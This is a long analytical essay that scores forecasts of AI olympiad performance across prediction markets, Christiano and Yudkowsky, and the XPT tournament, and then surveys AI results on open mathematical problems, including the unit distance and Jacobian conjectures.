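### The copy marked "N/A" and the stricter markets

A stored copy of the Manifold question shows a different outcome, "Resolved N/A" (cancelled), dated 9 December. This label almost certainly belongs to a separate sweepstakes version, in which traders could win prizes worth real money. The copy shows no traders and lists Manifold as the question's manager. In the comments on a similar copy, a trader asked why the sweepstakes market had closed. The reply was that someone had set it up "in haste" and that the resolution criteria weren't good enough for a sweepstakes.

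The dates support this explanation. The copy marked "N/A" also contains comments from spring 2025, in which traders are still arguing about the coming contest. The label's date, 9 December, must therefore be in 2024, seven months before OpenAI and Google announced their scores, so the label can't be a ruling on them.

The rules of real-money markets led to a different answer. Polymarket had a question on whether an AI would win olympiad gold by the end of 2025, with about $1 million in trading. Its resolution sources were the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, a competition funded by the trading firm XTX Markets for AI models that their developers share publicly. Shares that paid one dollar if the answer was "no" cost 99.9 cents in the late trades listed on Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*. The July results didn't count under those rules because neither lab had won the Grand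 Challenge or the prize.

Kalshi's market *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* had similar rules, and the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets were to verify the outcome. These rules support the Manifold trader's explanation that real-money prices were lower because of an open-source condition.

A person could therefore have predicted correctly that AI would reach a gold score in July 2025 and still have lost money on Polymarket. The strict rules are still defensible, because if developers must release a system before the contest, outsiders can run it and confirm that it had no help. But the price on such a market combines the chance that AI is good enough with the chance that a lab releases its best model to the public, and most forecasters of AI progress care about the first.

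### Was the hardest problem ever solved?

Whether Christiano's 4% forecast about the hardest problem came true depends on which problem his rule picks. The rule picks problem 6, with two exceptions. It picks problem 3 if problem 6 is geometry, or if problem 6 is algebra and problem 3 is combinatorics. The table shows each problem's field and Evan Chen's difficulty rating for 2024 and 2025. The 2025 results are for both OpenAI's and Google's models.

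| Problem | Field in 2024 | Chen's rating | Google's systems in 2024 | Field in 2025 | Chen's rating | OpenAI and Google in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | 5 | Solved | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved |
| 2 | Number theory | 25 | Solved | Geometry | 20 | Solved |
| 3 | Combinatorics | 45 | Unsolved | Number theory | 25 | Solved |
| 4 | Geometry | 10 | Solved | Number theory | 15 | Solved |
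| 5 | Combinatorics | 35 | Unsolved | Algebra | 15 | Solved |
| 6 | Algebra | 40 | Solved | Combinatorics | 50 | Unsolved |

In 2024 problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, so problem 3 is the one that counts under the rule. Google's systems failed to solve it, but they did solve problem 6, which only five contestants managed and which Google called the hardest in the competition. Someone who remembers only that AI solved problem 6 could easily think Christiano lost this forecast too.

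He had written the exception into his rule more than two years earlier for this kind of case, because he already expected machines to struggle with combinatorics. Chen also rated problem 3 harder than problem 6. Even if the rule had picked problem 6, the two to three days of computation that Luong and Lockhart reported for 2024 would have exceeded the contest's time limits.

In 2025 neither exception applied. Problem 6 was combinatorics and problem 3 was number theory, so the rule picks problem 6. No AI solved it, and Epoch AI infers from the marks that no language model even found the correct final answer.

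There is no sign that AI solved the hardest problem in 2022 or 2023 either, and Google described its 2024 score as the first at silver level. So the event to which Christiano gave a 4% chance did not happen, and his doubts about the hardest problems held up through 2025. His forecast for a gold medal did not hold up, because AI won gold without solving the hardest problem. If the perfect scores claimed in 2026 are genuine, AI solved every problem on that year's paper, including whichever one his rule would pick as the hardest, but one contest too late to count.

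### Which results would have been new information?

Shortly before the 2025 contest, Greg Burnham wrote an essay for Epoch AI about which results would show a new ability and which would mainly make headlines. He cared less about the colour of the medal than about whether AI could solve a problem that required a new idea, because that ability might carry over to other fields. We learn much less when AI solves a problem that only needs long, routine calculation, even if few contestants solve it.

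Burnham gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google entered it again, but only a 5% chance of impressing him with its creativity. Most of the 70% came from the chance that the exam would have at most one hard combinatorics problem, leaving five that AlphaProof could grind through. A gold medal won this way would attract attention but barely change his view of what AI could do.

He expected less from general-purpose language models, which could then solve only two of the six problems on the USA Mathematical Olympiad. He gave a 60% chance that at least one would solve three IMO problems, enough for bronze or silver. Any medal above bronze would mean that language models had become better at writing proofs, which would help mathematicians but perhaps nobody else. He gave only a 5% chance that a language model would either find a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6.

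Two language models then solved problem 3. On Burnham's wording the 5% event had happened, but he had expected problem 3 to be one of the two hardest, as it usually is, and Chen rated this one only 25. The problem asks about functions that satisfy a divisibility condition for all positive whole numbers. The method, which Burnham summarized as "do the obvious thing", is to substitute various numbers into the condition, especially primes, which produces most of the proof.

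After the contest, he argued that the paper had given AI almost no chance to show anything new. Chen rated five of the problems at 25 or below, which had happened only once before since 2000, and the sixth at 50, a rating he had given to only two other problems in that period. AI had already solved harder problems than those five. Gemini Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the American contest, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. A new system could therefore have finished on 35 points whether it was slightly or much better than those two.

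Burnham also read the proofs. On problem 1, which concerns lines covering a triangular grid of points, a person can see that one line must run along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle, and the problem soon reduces to a simple case. The models reached the same conclusion through paragraphs of algebra. He thought they lacked spatial intuition and had made up for it with more thinking time.

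He did see an advance in reliability. Each model had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap. The best public model had four attempts but solved only one of the problems he rated as medium. Computers can't automatically check proofs written in ordinary language, so getting five right at the first attempt suggests that the models could detect most of their own mistakes. Wei said that OpenAI's model "knew" it had no correct solution to problem 6.

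Burnham thought the gold medals revealed little, and his judgment deserves some trust because he had set most of his standards before the contest. But he had expected language models to solve about three problems, and they solved five. That result should have raised his estimate of how quickly they were learning to write proofs, even if it showed little about their creativity.

The 2026 paper was a better test than the 2025 paper of whether AI systems could solve the hardest problems. Alex Chui was the only member of the British team to solve either problem 3 or problem 6, and he solved both. His five teammates scored a total of one point on problem 3 and four on problem 6. A model with a perfect score must have solved both problems, which no one could have predicted from the 2025 results. Whether its solutions were creative depends on the proofs, as was the case for AlphaProof's solution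 to problem 6 in 2024.

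## Which olympiad forecasts came closest?

Yudkowsky gave a 16% chance of a gold-level AI system by the end of 2025 and Christiano gave 8%, so Yudkowsky did better by one bit on a logarithmic score. But both men expected AI to fall short, and Yudkowsky's Brier score of 0.71 is far worse than the 0.25 he would have received for answering 50%.

The table covers the forecasts from 2022 that the July 2025 results settled. It leaves out the 8% forecast on Metaculus, which was for an open-source system. The last column shows the Brier score each forecaster would have received if AI had missed gold.

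| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Brier score | Logarithmic score (bits) | Brier score if AI had missed gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold traders, February | 40% | 0.36 | 1.32 | 0.160 |
| A LessWrong reader, February | 30% | 0.49 | 1.74 | 0.090 |
| Yudkowsky, February | 16% | 0.71 | 2.64 | 0.026 |
| XPT domain experts, October | 8.6% | 0.84 | 3.54 | 0.007 |
| Christiano, February | 8% | 0.85 | 3.64 | 0.006 |
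| XPT superforecasters, October | 2.3% | 0.95 | 5.44 | 0.001 |

Every probability in the table is below 50%, so none of the forecasters predicted the gold medal. The ranking therefore shows how surprised each of them should have been.

The top two scores are weak evidence of insight into AI, because a single trader had just moved the Manifold price by 18 points and the LessWrong reader relied on intuition.

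The XPT's experts beat its superforecasters by 1.9 bits, nearly twice the gap between Yudkowsky and Christiano. That figure is fragile because it depends on a very small probability that researchers probably had to estimate from a few dates. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) had a similar problem combining 289 machine-learning researchers' answers about human-level AI. Different methods gave nearly the same median year, but the curves around it differed in steepness, which affects the small probabilities at the ends. If the superforecasters' true figure was 4% rather than 2.3%, the gap would shrink to 1.1 bits, while their Brier score would hardly change.

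### How much is one bit worth?

A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* translated the disagreement into a wager. Suppose Christiano and Yudkowsky each start with 1,000 units of play money and bet at nine to one, roughly midway between their probabilities. Christiano stakes 333 and Yudkowsky stakes 37. If AI wins gold, Yudkowsky ends with 1,333 and Christiano with 667, a ratio of two to one. If it doesn't, Christiano ends with 1,037 and Yudkowsky with 963. Christiano had accepted terms under which he could gain about an eighth of a bit or lose a whole one, which is fair if gold was as unlikely as he thought.

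Christiano also invited Yudkowsky to raise his forecast from "at least 16%", because he suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than one bit of credit if AI won gold. A public forecast of 30% would have gained Yudkowsky 1.9 bits over Christiano if AI won gold and lost him 0.4 bits if it didn't. Yudkowsky left his forecast at 16%, so he can't claim the larger margin.

One commenter would have increased Yudkowsky's weight by only about 5% after a win, and would have given him more credit for a gold medal in 2022 than for one in 2025. A 5% increase seems more reasonable than doubling his weight, because the result was very close. If OpenAI and Google had each scored one point less, and no other system had reached the cutoff, the last column of the table would apply, with the superforecasters first and the Manifold traders last.

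Zhang and colleagues point out that under yes/no scoring, someone who thought an event likely gets a bad score if it happens a week after the deadline, even though the forecast was nearly right. They prefer to ask for a probability at every date. The superforecasters still did badly by that measure, because their median for a gold medal was 2035. If AI had won in 2026 instead, their median would still have been nine years late. Yudkowsky and Christiano published no date-by-date probabilities for the gold medal, so their forecasts can be compared only at the one deadline.

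Christiano deserves some credit for giving AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, which it did not solve under his terms. His forecast has a Brier score of 0.002, but Yudkowsky gave no probability to compare it with. The result also supports the former olympiad jury member's view that gold was a much easier target than the hardest problem.

### Why a price from 2025 doesn't belong in the ranking

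On 12 July 2025, Manifold's market on the bet stood at 45%. Its Brier score of 0.30 would put it at the top of the table, but the traders were answering a much easier question. They knew that Google had come within a point of the gold cutoff in 2024 and that three of the four contests had passed without a gold medal, and they had seen how language models were doing on other competitions. Yudkowsky and Christiano had to estimate in 2022 whether anyone would build such systems.

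A forecast's score can depend heavily on when it was made. The market's price was about 85% at one point after Google's silver medal, which would have scored 0.02. That is much better than the traders did days before the contest, although they had more information by July 2025. A fair comparison needs forecasts made at about the same time and on the same terms. Even the XPT groups had the advantage of forecasting eight months after Christiano and Yudkowsky, with one fewer contest ahead of them. We therefore can't use the gap of a tenth of a bit between the XPT's experts and Christiano to rank them.

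### The XPT's other AI questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the two groups on four AI questions, including one about the olympiad. The other three were about scores on MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from school to postgraduate level; and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

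| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Experts' advantage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 1.2 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 1.8 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 1.1 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 1.9 |
| Average probability | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, the superforecasters by more each time. The experts' advantages add up to six bits, which on the simple Bayesian reading would mean trusting them about 65 times as much as the superforecasters. That much extra trust isn't justified, because the four outcomes all depended on whether language models would improve quickly. A person who was right about that would tend to do well on every question, so the four questions are closer to one test than to four separate ones.

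Two years before the olympiad result, *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) had already found that the XPT's superforecasters and experts were too sure that progress would be slow, the superforecasters more so. The XPT had asked about benchmark scores in 2024, which nobody knew yet, so Steinhardt compared its forecasts with newer ones on Metaculus. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, the level they thought it had only a 5% chance of passing, and a 15% chance that it would exceed the experts' 95th percentile. For MMLU, the chances were 50% and 30%.

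He ranked Metaculus and himself about equal at the top, followed by the XPT's experts, its superforecasters and the Hypermind forecasters. He acknowledged that he was grading his own forecasts and had only two questions to go on. A year earlier he had thought experts were even worse than other forecasters at predicting AI progress, but he had based that on hallway conversations. He guessed that experts do better when they write down numbers and have some money at stake.

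Expertise did not guarantee an accurate forecast. Wei had predicted a score of 30% on MATH for July 2025, but Google's Minerva model reached 50% in July 2022.

### All 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers, including questions on nuclear weapons, bioweapons and energy. On those 38, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

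Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that current trends would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule.

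A forecaster who applied the no-change rule to the olympiad would have given AI no chance of gold and received an infinite penalty under logarithmic scoring. A rule can therefore do very well across 38 questions and fail completely on the one that matters most for AI timelines. Likewise, the groups' similar overall accuracy doesn't make up for the superforecasters' worse record on AI, since the four AI questions are only a small part of the total.

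Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

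On both climate questions, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters, as they did with AI, but this time the experts were less accurate. The climate and AI experts were chosen for different knowledge, but perhaps people who specialise in a technology tend to expect more from it. If so, the experts did better on the AI questions partly because they were optimistic about a field that happened to move fast. Two climate questions are too few to show this, but they are a good reason not to treat the AI results as proof that the experts had better judgment.

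### Why did they underestimate AI?

A simple explanation is that forecasters in 2022 had no trend to extend, because no AI had a record of olympiad scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* provides some evidence for this. It reviewed a survey of 421 people run by the AI Digest, a project that explains AI developments. The respondents' median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They did worse on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, where they expected 62% and the best system scored 82%. Some of those who explained their Cybench forecasts had based them on the difficulty of the tasks rather than on past scores.

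These respondents may have done well on FrontierMath because they were forecasting one year ahead, not three, or because they were optimistic about AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Following a trend can also mislead forecasters. Many respondents expected AI companies' revenue to keep growing two- or threefold, but it grew almost fivefold.

The lack of a trend cannot explain the whole XPT miss, because MATH already had published scores in 2022. One participant cited Steinhardt's finding that forecasters had predicted 12.7% on MATH when the result was 50.3%, and took it as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". Both groups still underestimated progress, but they gave the three benchmark results higher probabilities than the olympiad result (about 30% against 8.6% for experts, and 12% against 2.3% for superforecasters). That fits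 the idea that having no past scores made the olympiad forecast worse.

After the 2025 contest, *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation*, a post in an online discussion, argued that an existing trend could have predicted the result. METR, a research organisation, measures how long tasks take a skilled person and how often an AI completes them. OpenAI's o3 model could do 20-minute tasks 80% of the time. The post assumed that unreleased models were nine months ahead of o3 and that the task length doubled every three months, which gives three doublings and 160 minutes. Contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem, so gold looked fairly likely.

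Other participants objected that the assumptions had been chosen with the result already known. One started from Gemini Deep Think's score of about 50% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad in May 2025, applied a similar doubling time and found that AI should have needed about four months longer than it did. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the method suggested a score above 80% by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI gives the actual figure as 72.6%. Even if the method worked for the olympiad, it could have helped only the traders of 2025, because METR had published no such trend in 2022.

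Christiano had warned that spending on theorem proving was low and could rise sharply. Google's silver medal in 2024 fits this well, because AlphaProof was a dedicated theorem prover. The 2025 gold medals fit it less well. In a thread that Willison quotes, OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the company's model was a general reasoning model, not one built for the olympiad. The investment explanation is still conjecture without figures for what the companies spent.

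There is better evidence that the gold medals came from the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. No XPT participant could have tried one in October 2022. Brown said that OpenAI had developed new techniques for tasks whose answers are hard to check, and that its model thought for hours, whereas its earlier o1 model thought for seconds. These are a company's claims about its own work, but there is little doubt that reasoning models won gold.

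Forecasters could still have expected faster progress without foreseeing reasoning models. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4 had already raised the best MATH score to 69.6% by June 2023, more than a year before o1. Steinhardt's forecast for that date was close, but he later found that he had overlooked one of the main improvements, training on more data. He had also expected only some of the improvements on his list to happen, and most did. He concluded that forecasters should leave room for causes of progress they haven't thought of. The superforecasters left very little room for such causes when they gave olympiad gold a 2.3% chance.

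Some of the gap between the groups may come from differences in what they knew. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, because they had missed the Minerva result. Steinhardt thought the experts might have done better simply because they heard about it in time. One XPT participant later said he had declined to forecast the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score months before the public. The missed Minerva result is direct evidence that ignorance of recent results hurt the superforecasters at first, but they had months to catch up and their final forecasts were still too low.

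The remaining possibility is that superforecasters had learned too much caution. They made their reputations on geopolitical questions, where dramatic change is rare, and caution also served them well on many of the 38 XPT questions. They were less wrong than the experts about hydrogen and carbon capture. This is consistent with a habit of expecting little change, but the evidence is indirect. A better test would check whether the individual superforecasters who gave olympiad gold the lowest probabilities were also the most accurate on the slow-moving questions.

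## Which open problems has AI solved, apart from the Millennium Prize Problems?

*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) points out that the 2025 Olympiad gold medals didn't necessarily mean AI would do well at research, because Olympiad problems have known answers. But mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone started trying them because of the medals. About a year later, AI had found counterexamples to two famous conjectures.

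### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, whose problems are unpublished, falls between olympiad problems and research. Its first three tiers run from advanced undergraduate problems to ones that could take a specialist days. Tier 4 began with 50 problems that professional mathematicians wrote to resemble pieces of their own research. Each problem has a definite answer, such as a number or a formula, that a computer can check and that is meant to be very hard to guess.

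The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025. Epoch AI later found errors in many of the benchmark's problems and published a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set that September, then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved. Flawed problems may have lowered the early scores, but they can't explain a rise that large. OpenAI funded much of the benchmark and has access to many of its problems, which is a reason for a little extra caution about its model's score.

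A high score still doesn't show that a model can do research. As at the olympiad, every problem already has a known solution. As with MATH, a computer marks only the final answer, so a model can get full marks by extrapolating a pattern from small cases. Garry's List, a blog, describes a problem that a model solved in one of eleven attempts. The answer key shows which attempt worked, but a researcher with eleven conflicting answers and no key would have to find out which one, if any, is right.

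Epoch AI keeps a separate list, FrontierMath: Open Problems, of problems that nobody had solved when it chose them. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, AI had solved two of these by late summer 2026, but none in the two hardest categories, "Major Advance" and "Breakthrough". Around the same time, AI had a nearly perfect score on the hardest problems with known answers.

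### Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left hundreds of open questions. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Britain, lists them on a website. The problems suit AI testing well because there are so many and most are short to state. But "open" on the site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution.

That led to a mistake in October 2025, when an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of these problems. Bloom objected that the model had found existing papers containing solutions he hadn't known about, and the executive deleted his post. Finding a forgotten paper is useful, particularly when it uses different terms from the question, but it isn't evidence that a model can prove something new.

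Better evidence came that winter. In December 2025 The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* reported the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt's claim that GPT-5 had solved an open problem in algebraic geometry with no human help. The proof used techniques from a different part of that field and was still awaiting peer review. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, Harmonic's system for writing Lean proofs, solved Erdős problem 728, which asks when one product of factorials divides another. Terence Tao judged that AI had done this more or less autonomously and that nobody seemed to have published the result before, although similar results with similar proofs existed.

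The same month, Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems* reported that Neel Somani, a software engineer, had pasted an open problem into ChatGPT and received a full solution 15 minutes later. He then checked the proof formally with Harmonic's tool.

None of these stories includes how often the models failed. Daniel Litt, a number theorist, has observed that the best autonomous work came from running AI through whole lists of problems and keeping the ones it solved. Epoch AI gave several models the same fixed budget on 68 open Erdős problems and counted the failures as well. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other models solved none. This rate probably understates how much AI has achieved on the full list, because people had already spent months using AI to remove the easier problems.

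### The unit distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had solved the unit distance problem. Bloom had included it in a list of his top ten Erdős problems, published on 16 April. He was tired of hearing that Erdős's problems were trivial and had stayed open only because nobody had tried them. He expected AI to make progress on at least a couple of the ten eventually.

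The question is how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. In 1946 Erdős showed that a grid does better if you pick a longer distance and then shrink the whole grid until that distance equals 1. Take √65, for example. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a point well inside the grid has 16 others at that distance, but only four at distance 1. Multiplying 65 by 17 doubles the number of neighbours to 32, and other primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 have the same effect. But each extra prime also makes the distance longer, so the grid has to be bigger. The best compromise gives about

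n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does fundamentally better, so that for any fixed ε above zero the count eventually stays below n^(1+ε). The best upper limit that anyone has proved is a constant times n^(4/3), which dates from 1984.

The model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances.

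The proof starts from Erdős's grid. Its points correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Erdős kept this number system fixed and used more and more primes, while the model kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems, known as number fields.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version that needs only one ordinary prime, such as 101. In a suitable number field, 101 splits into f pairs of factors, where f grows with the size of the field. There are k + 1 choices for each pair, and so (k + 1)^f combinations. Not every combination corresponds to a number in the field, but the combinations fall into a limited number of classes, so at least one class contains many of them. Dividing members of that class by one another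 leads to many numbers of length exactly 1.

This works only if the number of classes doesn't grow too fast. Number theorists had known since the 1960s how to build infinite sequences of fields in which the number of classes stays below c^f for a fixed c. With k large enough, (k + 1)^f exceeds c^f by a wide enough margin for the proof. The last step maps a bounded region of the field's integers, suitably scaled, onto the plane. The resulting set has at most B^f points and at least ½A^f unit distances, where A and B are fixed and A is larger than B. The ratio log A / log B doesn't depend on f, so the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount however large the set becomes.

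That amount is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in the simplified proof. Will Sawin of Princeton raised it to 0.014114, according to Senger's *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026). Nobody knows where between 1.014 and 4/3 the true exponent lies.

OpenAI says it was testing a general-purpose model, not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem, on a collection of Erdős problems. The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to improve the write-up. OpenAI asked Litt to check the proof because he knew the number theory involved, and he was soon convinced. He and eight other mathematicians then wrote the simplified version. They found the model's argument more complicated than necessary because it controlled many primes where one was enough.

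### How deep was the unit distance proof?

Noga Alon, who has heard Erdős lecture on the problem, believes every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry has thought about it. He called the solution outstanding. Jacob Tsimerman would accept it for any journal, and Timothy Gowers would have recommended it without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals.

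But Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample. He had misheard the news on a call and spent an evening believing that AI had proved the conjecture, which he thought might mean the end of his profession. A proof seemed to him to need a major new idea, but he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He didn't claim that the model had found this one that way.

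He suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this proof, a few hints might be enough: look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's grid, and try number fields of increasing size while keeping the primes small. He guesses that experts would have needed a much longer list to find Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about a related Erdős problem, on how many different distances there must be between n points. He admits that he is "speculating wildly".

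I find the hint measure useful, but it is easy to apply too generously once the answer is known. Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number fields and failed. He had thought of letting the fields grow, but found the idea frightening because so many choices interact and such attempts often fail. Sawin explains that the obvious first step is also discouraging, because replacing the Gaussian integers with any other single number field of the right type gives Erdős's bound again, with no sign that a sequence of fields would do better.

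Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had come together a month earlier and spent as long on the problem as they did on reading the solution, but nobody had a particular reason to bring them together. Bloom similarly explains that a person would have needed to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove something Erdős believed, persist with number fields and know the relevant theory. Few people, if any, met all four conditions. The model knew the theory, and most of its recorded reasoning went into looking for a counterexample.

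*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) partly tested how unusual the discovery was by running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the problem without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, the model had produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's proof. However, the researchers already knew the answer, and they describe the draft as pursuing a bound rather than proving one. Still, the result suggests that other models could find the idea once someone gave them the problem.

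Wood also criticised the original write-up for not properly citing closely related work. We would normally assume that a person who left out such papers hadn't read them, but a language model was probably trained on them, so it is hard to tell how original the idea was.

### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps made from polynomials. For example, the map

F(x, y) = (x + y², y)

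sends the point (1, 2) to (5, 2). Another polynomial map, which sends (u, v) to (u − v², v), takes it back again. The conjecture proposes a simple test for when such an inverse exists.

The test uses the Jacobian determinant, which is calculated from a map's derivatives and measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. For F, it is 1 everywhere. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map has an inverse in some small region around that point, but it may not have one as a whole. For example, the function e^z, which isn't a polynomial, has a local inverse everywhere but no global inverse, because it takes the value 1 at both 0 and 2πi.

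The Jacobian conjecture, posed by Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939, is that a polynomial map over the complex numbers has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. This is easy to prove in one variable, because a polynomial with a constant nonzero derivative is linear. Generations of mathematicians failed to settle the conjecture for more variables, and Stephen Smale put it on his 1998 list of 18 problems for the next century.

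In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the conjecture was false. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* reports that he attached a formula for a counterexample and credited Claude Fable 5, which he said had been "working during the World Cup final".

A counterexample like this is much easier to check than a long proof. A computer algebra program can multiply out the determinant and confirm that all the variables cancel. Finding two different points that the map sends to the same place then proves that it has no inverse. Akhil Mathew, the University of Chicago mathematician who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Fortune (2026) that one can verify the result, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story".

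People therefore chose the problem and gave it to the model. It is less clear how much Alpöge steered the search, and he didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment.

Andrew Blumberg, another mathematician, said that the result was exactly what he expected AI to be able to do, and that it "tells us essentially nothing" beyond the fact that there are a lot of polynomials, which people struggle to check and machines don't. I think this undersells the result. There are infinitely many polynomial maps, so no machine can check them all, and decades of searching with fast computers hadn't produced a counterexample, so something must have narrowed the search. But Blumberg is right that a bare formula doesn't explain why the conjecture fails, and until somebody explains how Claude reached it, we can't tell whether it did so through an idea or a very efficient search.

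### OpenAI's release of October 2026

On 6 October OpenAI published a collection of results from a model it hadn't released. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, counts 377 results. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) counts 722 manuscripts. The most likely explanation is that many results have more than one manuscript. Quanta mentions two different proofs of one result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and the two counts give an average of 1.9 manuscripts per result. If so, 377 is the better measure of what OpenAI claims to have solved.

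The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The zeta function has infinitely many zeros in the strip where the real part lies between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of these zeros have real part ½, while the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is only that their real parts are all at most some fixed number below 1. Even that was far beyond earlier results, which showed only that the zeros stay away from the edge of the strip by a margin that shrinks to zero as you go up.

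According to Quanta, almost all the results came from giving the model a simple prompt, so they are better evidence of what the model can do unaided than Alpöge's long collaboration with Claude on the full Riemann hypothesis.

The results also still need a lot of checking. Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warns that the results without one could contain errors. A count of the results whose Lean statements outsiders have reviewed would be more informative than either 377 or 722. Someone who refereed one manuscript every working day would need almost three years to finish. Tao had warned at the International Congress of Mathematicians that summer that proofs might soon arrive faster than people could review them.

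Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic each claimed to have disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a central assumption in computer science that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed about 25 years ago. It concerns the puzzle of whether n yes/no variables can be set to meet a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. Cleverer methods reduce the base from 2 to about 1.31, but under the hypothesis no method can reduce it below some fixed number greater than 1.

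They and Ryan Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis publicly, said in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* that they were helping to organise an independent review. Two companies made the same claim on the same day, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't replace that review.

### High-rank elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. Number theorists study its rational points, the solutions in which x and y are both fractions. From one such point you can often construct infinitely many others by drawing lines through known points and finding where they meet the curve again. The rank is the number of independent starting points needed to reach all the rest, apart from a finite number of exceptions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1. Nobody knows whether ranks can be arbitrarily large.

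In 2024, Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found an elliptic curve of rank at least 29, the first improvement on the record in 18 years. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* challenged AI to reach 30. Such a curve appeared on a public leaderboard on 20 August 2026, credited to Claude with Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell. The same team reached 31 three days later. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that they used a relatively simple prompt and an internal version of Claude, and that Alpöge and Howell both knew a lot about elliptic curves already.

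The record lasted eight weeks, until theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, announced on 17 October that Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had found a curve of rank at least 32. By 19 November, Quanta was describing the race as a sign of AI's current limits.

Those limits are narrower than they sound, since Claude's team had gained two ranks in a few days after people had taken 18 years to gain one. But the team wouldn't have lost the record so soon if Claude were far ahead of people at this kind of search. Epoch AI had also hoped that any AI solution would come from a useful new idea, and it rated the problem only "moderately interesting". A single curve of any rank can't show that ranks are unbounded, because that would take an infinite family of examples or a theoretical argument.

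*A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it* (Mackenzie, 2026) describes a human record on gaps between prime numbers that AI soon overtook.

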